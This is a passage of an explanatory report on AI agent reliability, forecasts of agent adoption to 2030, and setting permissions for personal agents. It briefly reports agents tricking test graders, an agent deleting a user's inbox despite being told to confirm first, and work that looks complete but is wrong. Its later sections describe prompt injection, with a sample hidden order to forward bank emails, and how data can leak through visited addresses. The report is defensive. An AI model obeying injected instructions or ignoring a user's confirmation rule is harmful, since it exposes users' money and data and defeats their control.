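The formula can be checked against the 80% horizons METR measured. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 METR measured. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it predicts about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The gap is even larger in METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, where the formula predicts 4 hours 40 minutes and METR measured 1 hour 3 minutes. Each of these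 values is noisy, but the formula overestimated the agent's reliability in all three cases.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task. His formula is

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the overall length scale. If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the start will probably reach the end. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong and put most models near 0.6.

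If an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, it is more likely to finish very long tasks than an agent with constant risk and the same 50% horizon. It is less likely to finish short tasks, because more of its failures come in the first minutes. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon of a 12-hour model shrinks from 10 minutes under constant risk to about 37 seconds. The same value predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still too long but much closer to the measured 27 minutes.

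The 37-second figure is an estimate that depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, because they nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data is. But Ord notes that at 99%, Hamilton's curve gives a horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

### Reliability is different from average accuracy

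An agent with an average success rate of 80% might complete four kinds of errand every time and always fail at a fifth, or it might have a one-in-five chance of failing at any errand. In the first case, a user can learn by trial which errands to hand over. In the second, a perfect record last week is little help in predicting whether the agent will succeed today.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by running each task several times and counting only the tasks where every run succeeds. Under Ord's formula, if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, succeeding four times in a row would be as difficult as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so requiring four successes would divide the horizon by four. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) made this comparison on METR's data and found that the horizon was divided by only 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian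 (2026), who found that an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Failures cluster on particular tasks, so an agent's track record on a task is more useful than its average success rate suggests. A user whose agent has correctly filed four expense claims has decent grounds to trust it with the fifth. But METR's tasks are the same on every run, while a shop can redesign its returns page or change its policy between one refund and the next. Some of the agreement between runs may also come from technical faults shared by runs that METR launched together.

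The clustering also weakens Hamilton's interpretation. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the hard ones produce most of the early failures, and the combined curve seems to show a falling risk even when the risk within each task is constant. Zhao simulated this situation and got a κ of 0.53. On METR's original tasks, and under assumptions that can't be checked against the data, Zhao finds evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but on the newer tasks the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. People supervising an agent would need to watch its first minutes most closely if the risk falls as it works and its last minutes if the risk rises, but existing data isn't enough to determine which is true.

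### When could an agent do a day's work at 99%?

Ord's formula implies that an AI would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours (8 ÷ 0.0145) to succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks. That is 46 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, or about 5.5 doublings. Reaching it would take 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 39 months if it doubles every seven.

In the Opus 4.5 test, the measured 80% horizon was 3.4 times shorter than the formula predicted, and closing that gap takes another 1.8 doublings. If the same shortfall applies at 99%, it delays these dates by 7 months at the faster pace and by 12 or 13 months at the slower one. Hamilton's curve with κ at 0.6 adds a far longer delay.

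| How success falls with task length | Doublings needed from 12 hours | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.5 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Constant rate, corrected for the shortfall at 80% | 7.3 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Falling rate, κ = 0.6 | 9.6 | April 2029 | September 2031 |

The early dates hardly change if the projection starts from the week-long horizon reported in November. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the constant rate gives late 2027 and the corrected rate gives spring 2028. The choice of curve moves the date by 16 to 28 months, about as much as the choice of doubling time, but public arguments about AI timelines are mostly about the doubling time.

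A 99% success rate may be too strict a standard. The people METR hired succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, as Ord points out, and did worse on longer ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that a fixed success rate therefore understates how fast models are approaching human performance. This objection is fair for difficult programming but weaker for errands, since most adults fail far less than half the time at tasks like returning a coat.

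### What the dates take for granted

All of these dates depend on the trend continuing. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the data so far would look the same if one were about to start. Growth has also been uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration since 2024 but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is much easier when a program can check the answers.

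It is less certain that the trend in software tasks extends to household tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to self-driving and to operating a computer by its screen, and finds that horizons grew at similar exponential rates but from very different levels. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes are penalized in very few of METR's tasks and that none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents. A refund claim has both features, since the shop has its own interests and a mistakenly accepted offer may be final.

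Errands have the advantage of being short. If chasing a refund takes a person half an hour, then under the constant-rate formula an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 34 hours to do it with 99% reliability. Astra's reported one-week horizon exceeds that. But if κ is 0.6, a 40-hour horizon supports only tasks of about two minutes at 99%. So even on the generous assumption that errands are as easy for an agent as software tasks, we can't tell whether Astra is already reliable enough to do them.

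The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By the constant-rate formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of six-hour tasks. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would lower the predicted 90% to 35%, the same as OpenAI's figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

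It doesn't explain the results at higher success rates. Naam calculates that agents achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for vague or impossible requests. These horizons are 41 and 33 times shorter, respectively, than those he extrapolates from METR's trend. As in the Opus 4.5 test, the agents fall furthest short when users need high reliability.

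In OpenAI's figures, success rose from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones between March and October. If the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, the constant-rate formula gives a doubling time of seven to eight months for both. That is close to METR's old trend and about half as fast as its new one. (Researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.) If this pace continued from October's level, agents would reach 99% success on a researcher's eight-hour tasks around 2031.

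Measured success rates also assume an adequate budget, since METR checks that an agent had enough to finish its task. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and one in ten used $23,000 or more. Much of that probably pays for many agents working at once, so these figures don't show what a single errand costs. But a company that sells a personal agent for a flat monthly fee has a reason to limit how long the agent thinks and how often it checks its own work, and with those limits the agent may succeed less often than it did in tests.

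Finally, the success rate matters less if someone notices the failures. In METR's tests, a program scores each attempt and reviewers look for agents that have tricked it, but most households have neither. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work that appears complete but contains mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, as happened with the coat.

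It helps a lot when an agent flags its own failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and flags nine in ten of its failures leaves one hidden failure per hundred tasks, the same as an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and flags none. On the constant-rate formula, the 90% horizon is about ten times as long as the 99% horizon. Flagging nine in ten failures is therefore equivalent to about 3.4 doublings of capability, which would take 14 to 24 months, provided that people can still undo the failures once they know about them.

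### Why forecasts of general AI differ by decades

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. This is a direct extrapolation at METR's usual success rates, and the November figures support it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. As Naam recounts, models in the scenario could complete software tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027, because the scenario assumed that AI would speed up AI research. In an April 2026 update, the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

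The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Experienced forecasters with strong records said 2047. These dates differ from the other forecasts partly because of how the panel defines AGI. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an agent could do months of programming long before it met that test.

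Some evidence now supports the feedback that *AI 2027* assumed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with access to internal data concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's very uncertain estimate was that AI use caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the faster pace.

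In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concludes from the same assessment that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam concludes that the scenario overestimated real task lengths by more than a hundredfold. They can both be right, because Zvi is comparing the speed of research, while Naam is comparing the tasks that agents complete at work.

Short forecasts, unlike long ones, assume that gains on work a program can score will carry over to work it can't. If they do, faster coding will speed up research of every kind, and the gains will then spread to other professions. METR's November measurements are some evidence against this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also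 did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. However, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People can decide what to delegate before 2030 without knowing when general AI will arrive. A forecaster who expects it in 2050 could still expect agents to handle refund claims with 99% reliability by 2028, because that work requires only a small part of the abilities in the panel's definition. Agents would need to understand what customers want, for example that someone who asks for her money back probably doesn't want store credit. A longer time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do this.

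## Judging forecasts of AI in daily life by 2030

An agent could become reliable enough to handle refund claims by 2028 and still handle very few of them in 2030. Shops and banks would have to give it access, someone would have to bear the loss when it accepted the wrong offer, and people would have to be willing to pay enough to cover its running costs. A forecast of adoption depends on these conditions as well as on capability, so it can be wrong even if models improve on schedule.

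### Taking a forecast apart

The card network Mastercard forecasts that by 2030 one in ten online shoppers will routinely use AI agents to buy things. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard*, the company also estimates that AI-driven spending could reach £370 billion a year worldwide. Before relying on such a forecast, a reader should check exactly what it predicts, who made it and what they stand to gain, which conditions must all hold, and what would count against it.

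The one-in-ten figure is fairly precise. It covers only people who let the agent pay, not those who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy for themselves. "Routinely" is vaguer, since it could mean weekly groceries or one flight a year. The £370 billion figure is much weaker, because hardly any outcome could contradict a claim about what spending "could" reach. Mastercard could be right, but it had little reason to publish a low number, since it earns fees when people pay by card and in 2026 launched services for retailers that want to deal with agents.

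A forecast that needs several things to happen can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely. If it needs five things, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice the conditions affect each other. For example, shops have more reason to admit agents that are popular, and agents become more useful as more shops admit them. If the five always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80%.

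A reader can also choose a warning sign in advance. For example, if fewer than 2% of online shoppers were buying through an agent every month at the end of 2028, that share would have to grow more than fivefold in two years to reach 10%.

### What people forecast for driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars by about 2020 are useful because their dates have passed. In 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2018, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, announced it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. In April 2019, Tesla's Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

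Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. As for the million trips a day, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 51,000 a day in California in September 2026, its busiest month there.

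The first assumption to fail was about reliability. By the mid-2010s, cars could drive themselves well on ordinary roads, and forecasters expected that a few more years of work would deal with the rest. But a taxi with nobody at the wheel also has to handle events that a driver might meet once in many thousands of miles. Rare problems like these also explain why the tasks an AI system can complete 99% of the time are shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time.

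Forecasters also overestimated how quickly a service that worked in one city would spread to others. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Waymo kept its permits, but six years after launching in Phoenix it was still adding one area at a time.

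Sceptics' forecasts have also missed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2018 that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they chose. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has questioned whether it should count, because people remotely help cars that get stuck, so the disagreement is partly about what he predicted.

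### Robotaxi rides

In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. This is one of the better forecasts for 2030 because it specifies a share, a country and a date, and because the panel as a whole has no commercial interest in ride-hailing.

The share has to slightly more than double every year to go from 0.27% to 20% in six years. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so if the market stayed the same size, the forecast implies a little over 500,000 a week by September 2026. California alone supplied about 357,000, and Waymo also operates in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and other cities, so growth was probably close to the forecast.

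Recent growth in California is too slow to meet the forecast, though. Hubbard finds that rides in September were up 50% from a year earlier, but that rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. If the national share grows by 50% a year from the level the forecast implies for September, it will reach only about 5% by the end of 2030.

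The share of miles driven empty is another figure to watch. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars may have been driving empty to prepare for new areas, since the state had approved service across 18 counties in August. If the share stays near half once those areas open, the problem is probably a shortage of passengers rather than permits, especially as Waymo's rate of reported collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters.

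### Purchases by shopping agents

Figures for AI shopping differ mostly because they count different things. Before Black Friday, the software company Salesforce predicted that AI agents could account for $75.8 billion of sales, about a fifth of the week's worldwide online total, according to TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026). IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) describes the same $75.8 billion as sales that AI and agents would influence. In Salesforce's survey, only 8% of consumers had ever let AI buy something for them. If the customer in the refund story had asked a chatbot to suggest a warm coat and then bought one herself, her $180 could have counted towards the $75.8 billion.

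Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, counting only orders that an agent placed itself. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found 197 times as many of these orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 season. Meta's Muse placed 53% of them in the week to 29 November. But Forter doesn't give the number of orders, so the total could still be small.

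The payments company Stripe reported that agents placed about $20 million of orders through its digital wallet, Link, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, 2,000 times as much. This comparison understates the agents' share because Link carries only part of the agent transactions that Stripe handles, as Stripe economist Ernie Tedeschi notes in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

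Other counts are also small. iProUP cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that agents placed about 500 of some 320 million Uber trips and orders in the last week of October, or roughly one in 640,000.

Forecasts for 2030 are far higher, but they mostly count something broader than orders placed by agents. The table compares Mastercard's forecast with those in EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), iProUP's *Un informe reveló cómo el comercio agéntico ya transforma las compras online* (2026), which covers Bain, and The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, which cites McKinsey. All four forecasts come from companies or consultancies that sell to retailers.

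| Forecaster | Forecast for 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | One in ten online shoppers | People who routinely buy and pay through agents |
| EMARKETER, market research | Nearly $300 billion, or 15% of US online sales | "AI-driven commerce", already about 3% in 2026 |
| Bain, consultancy | $300 billion to $500 billion in the US, up to 25% of online sales | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete |
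| McKinsey, consultancy | Up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue | Revenue that agents "orchestrate" |

EMARKETER's figure of 3% for 2026 is 15 times Bain's 0.2%. One figure is American and the other global, but most of the gap probably comes from people who take advice from AI and then complete the purchase themselves. If purchases completed by agents grew only as fast as EMARKETER's total, which rises fivefold as a share of sales, they would reach about 1% of online spending by 2030. To reach 10%, their share would have to double roughly every nine months.

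They have been growing much faster than that. Inc. Russia reports that daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November and doubled in the final month. However, Muse launched on 8 September, so the starting point was close to zero, and growth in new channels tends to slow quickly. Visits to American shops from AI tools grew 670% on Cyber Monday in 2025 but 91% in 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). In September, the software company Adobe had forecast 88% growth. It got so close because it was predicting a quantity it already measured, only a few months ahead.

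On Black Friday, agents spent 95% more through Link than on the previous Friday. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that the analyst Eric Seufert found this weak. It also gives Adobe's figures for all American online retail, which rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two Fridays. On those numbers, agents' share of spending fell by over 40%, on a day when people had good reason to look for bargains. One possible explanation is that agents mostly buy things other than physical goods, which made up only about a third of agent spending through Link in a week of November. Travel made up more than 40%.

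### Robots in the home

A forecast about "home robots" can come true without any general-purpose robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, mostly vacuum cleaners and other single-purpose machines. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, few of them to homes.

In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast shipments of more than 250,000 humanoid robots in 2030, almost all for industry. To reach that number from 13,000, shipments would have to double about every 14 months. Even then, very few households would have a humanoid.

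In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it that month, a person wearing a headset controlled it remotely for every chore, and the robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. It may have improved since, but the test shows why sales are a poor measure of autonomy. A better measure would be how many hours of housework robots do each week without a remote operator, a year after delivery.

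### Cost, access and liability

Personal agents are cheap for users in 2026, but someone else is covering part of the cost. Landymore notes that agents cost more to run than chatbots, and that Meta, which offers Muse free, hopes to cover the cost with fees on purchases. Muse had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). If Meta had earned a 3% fee on all agent spending through Link that weekend, including orders placed by its rivals' agents, it would have made $600,000, or 6 cents per user. Forecasts of free agents in 2030 therefore depend on much cheaper computing, many more purchases, or another source of money such as subscriptions or advertising.

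An agent's access depends on companies that may see it as a competitor. Amazon blocks outside agents, including Muse, while developing its own shopping tools. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) finds that retailers are split on agent access and face growing pressure from shoppers.

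Shops can easily exclude AI agents because of how the agents check out. In the last week of November, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a connection that the shop sets up for agents. A shop that blocks automated browsers to keep out bots will also block agents that use its web pages, perhaps without meaning to. Forter advises shops against such blocking, though it also sells tools for telling good agents from bad ones.

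Banks and insurers need to know who will pay for mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, and that Wells Fargo introduced terms on 24 November that make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. Losses are also hard to price. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, tested purchases made inside ChatGPT and found that 34% of the data fraud models usually rely on was missing. The Paypers adds that the checkout approved orders a competent system should have declined.

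New laws may matter less than how regulators apply the existing ones. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises a joint statement by four British regulators, who welcome personal agents but say that consumer law already applies and that businesses remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Companies can therefore launch agents now, but one well-publicised loss could bring enforcement quickly, as the Cruise accident did.

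### What people say they would trust an agent to do

The British regulators' report, as Lewis Silkin describes it, cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Two other surveys give higher figures for buying because they ask different questions. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 23% of American adults in Visa's holiday survey trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. The login company Okta found that 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, while 67% were unlikely to. In a poll by the marketing company Zeta, only 9% would let AI buy a gift unchecked.

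Support for agents that buy on their own ranges from 9% to 31% depending on the survey's wording, so a forecaster can find a survey to support almost any view. People's behavior is better evidence. Salesforce and the fraud-prevention firm Accertify each report that 8% of people have let an agent buy something, close to the lower survey answers.

Trust also depends on results. In another survey cited by the British regulators, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. iProUP reports that Visa had 22 agents make 15 purchases each of a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device, and that 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. If both figures held in ordinary use, about a quarter of users (60% of 43%) would give up after each purchase. Stripe's data is compatible with that estimate, since over half of the people who bought something through an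 agent later did so again. Some of the rest may not have needed anything else yet.

Attitudes to AI in general seem to move slowly. A Pew Research Center survey released in August 2026 found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*. But Pew's figure had already reached 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025, so it barely changed over three years in which far more people began using AI. These numbers don't support forecasts that depend on the public becoming comfortable with AI, or forecasts in which growing fear stops adoption, because people kept adopting AI while they were worried about it.

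### Does adoption have to be slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will lag well behind capability. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products that use them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods. Better models do little to speed up changes in how people work, which depend on how fast people learn, firms reorganise and regulators respond. Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from it because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

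"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. It also warns against judging adoption by how many people have tried AI. In one survey it discusses, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the technology assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

An obvious objection is that Muse reached 10 million active users about two months after launch, and shops did not have to rebuild anything first. The share of agent orders on Forter's network placed through ordinary web pages rose from 15% in the week of Muse's American launch to 80% by late November. An agent that can use pages made for people avoids much of the reorganisation that delayed adoption of the electric motor, as long as shops don't block it.

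Yet agent use so far fits the distinction between trying and using. Accertify found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but they made up well under 1% of purchases. Its chief executive, Greg Dukat, describes adoption as wide but shallow, COINTURK reports. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about how much work people hand over, but less so about how long they take to start. Their argument is also stronger for robotaxis, which need cars, depots and permits in each new city, than for online errands. If agents completed purchases worth 3% of online spending by the end of 2028, a 15-fold rise in two years, it would be hard to argue that shopping follows the pattern they describe.

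### Scenarios for 2030

Official bodies have mostly published scenarios, which describe several possible futures without choosing one. In work it began publishing in 2023, the UK Government Office for Science built five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries cooperate. In "AI Disappoints", systems improve less than people hoped and many businesses struggle to benefit. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", very capable systems are used across much of the economy, and nobody is sure they will stay under control.

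The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* in 2026. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, draws on the same scenarios and treats both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration as plausible. The slow and fast scenarios differ mainly in whether more computing power and data keep producing better models, and whether AI begins to speed up AI research.

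Those are questions about capability, so the OECD's scenarios give little guidance on how many people will have an agent or ride in a robotaxi. The British set is more useful because it treats use as a separate variable. By late 2026, models could reportedly finish programming tasks that take a person a week, which is evidence against a stall. Yet agents completed only around 0.2% of online spending by value. Someone planning for 2030 should therefore consider the possibility that agents will be able to do most household errands but people, shops and banks will let them do only a few, a combination that neither "slow" nor "fast" describes well.

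## Deciding what a system may do before it starts

The main limits a user can set before a personal agent starts work are which accounts it can open, whether it may only read them or also act in them, how much it can spend, when its permission expires, and which decisions it must always bring back to the user. The usual advice is to grant no more access than the job requires. TechRadar's *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data* points out that an agent that summarises email needs to read it but doesn't need to write or delete it. Similarly, an agent that files documents needs access to only one folder rather than a whole drive.

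A limit is much stronger if software outside the model enforces it than if it exists only as an instruction, which the model may not follow. An agent with a £50 prepaid card can't spend £60, however badly it misunderstands its task. By contrast, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote on X that she had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox.

Some of the limits people care about most are hard to enforce in software. The customer who returned her coat could have set a spending cap in seconds, but few products have a setting for "don't accept store credit". She would have had to write that as an instruction and hope the agent followed it.

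### When an agent should ask

A user can allow some actions outright and forbid others. For the rest, she can compare what a request for approval saves with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses) and r the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review removes the share c of that loss, so the agent should ask when

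p × L × c > r

Suppose the agent wants to buy a washing machine for £400. If there is a 1% chance that the purchase is a mistake that loses the whole £400, and the user would notice half of such mistakes when asked, then asking saves £2 on average. Reading the request takes her perhaps 20 seconds, which costs about 8p if her time is worth £14.40 an hour, so the agent should ask. If the chance of a mistake, the share she notices and the cost of her time stay the same, it should ask about any purchase above £16.

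The table applies the rule to other cases, all with invented probabilities and a catch rate of 0.5.

| Action | p | L | Average saving from asking | Ask, if a review costs 8p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a £400 washing machine, no returns | 1% | £400 | £2 | Yes |
| Buy the same machine, with a return that costs £10 of trouble | 1% | £10 | 5p | No |
| Open an email | 0.01% | £20 | 0.1p | No |
| Transfer £100,000 for a house | 0.0001% | £100,000 | 5p | No |

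The second row shows how much depends on whether the user can undo the action. A good returns policy can protect her better than an approval prompt, because it also covers mistakes she would have missed. The third row shows why agents shouldn't ask about everything. Asking before opening each of 50 emails a day would take nearly 17 minutes of her time, worth £4, to save 5p.

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but people who get many requests tend to read them less carefully. If constant, unnecessary questions about emails lowered the user's catch rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the request about the washing machine would save only 40p instead of £2.

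### Where the rule fails

Usually nobody knows p, the agent's true error rate. A common statistical rule of thumb implies that even after 100 purchases without a mistake, it could still be as high as 3%. At 3% the agent should ask before any purchase above roughly £5, and at 0.1% only above £160. A good record is also little help once someone is trying to trick the agent, since an attacker chooses when and how to make it fail.

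Most people would reject the answer in the last row of the table. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £100,000 costs only 10p on average, but the loss would ruin many households, and they would happily spend 20 seconds to make it less likely. The average is a poor guide to losses that a person can't recover from, and it can't be calculated when nobody can put a price on the loss, as when an agent sends private photographs to the wrong person.

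The rule also fails when someone else bears the loss. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives the example of an agent that looks through a user's contacts to send invitations. If the agent reveals a friend's new address to a former partner, the friend suffers and the user may never find out. A user who counted only her own losses would let the agent send the invitations unchecked.

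Some actions should therefore always require the user's approval, whatever the formula gives. They include payments large enough to do lasting damage, anything she can't undo, agreements that bind her, messages that disclose other people's information, and changes to the agent's own permissions. Accepting the store credit belongs on this list because it was a binding agreement. If she couldn't tolerate even an occasional loss from an action, she should forbid it altogether, since a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.5 approves half of the harmful requests.

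### How a web page can give an agent orders

An agent's model reads its user's instructions and the material it is working on, such as emails and web pages, as one stream of text, and it has no certain way to tell which words are instructions from its user. Someone can exploit this by hiding instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a fake delivery notice might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward recent messages from the bank.

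Developers train models to ignore hidden instructions and add filters to detect them, but attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Asking the user for approval before opening an email does little to help, because she can see only the sender and the subject line and would catch almost none of the hidden instructions.

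Narrow permissions help even when every filter has failed. If the agent can read email but can't send anything out, it can't forward the bank's messages, even if the model tries to. If its card holds £50, an attacker can take no more than that. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from ordinary security flaws. When the researcher Patrick Wardle found a way to hijack Muse through its Mac app, Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* noted that an attacker could use whatever permissions the user had already granted.

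Meta's *Practical AI agent security* turns this into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read content from untrusted sources, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should work under a person's supervision or another reliable check.

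A refund agent has to read the shop's emails, search the customer's inbox and write replies, so it can't do its job without all three abilities. Even read-only access to email can be unsafe if the agent can also open web pages, because it can leak what it has read by including it in the addresses it visits.

### What Meta says about Muse

Muse also has all three properties, and Meta has published an unusual amount about how it tries to limit the damage. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Muse runs in a sealed-off part of its virtual machine, and the services that protect the user run outside that part. This separation matters because Muse can build its own tools and edit itself.

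Muse's model doesn't see the user's passwords. A separate store holds them and supplies them when Muse carries out an authorised action. Meta adds in its guide for British users that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in connected email. An agent that could use these would be able to take over many other accounts. For payments, Stripe's Link wallet issues a card number that works for a single purchase, SiliconANGLE reports. A thief who stole the number afterwards could do little with it, but it doesn't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing.

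A second agent, Sentinel, checks what Muse does. According to Meta's American launch statement (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

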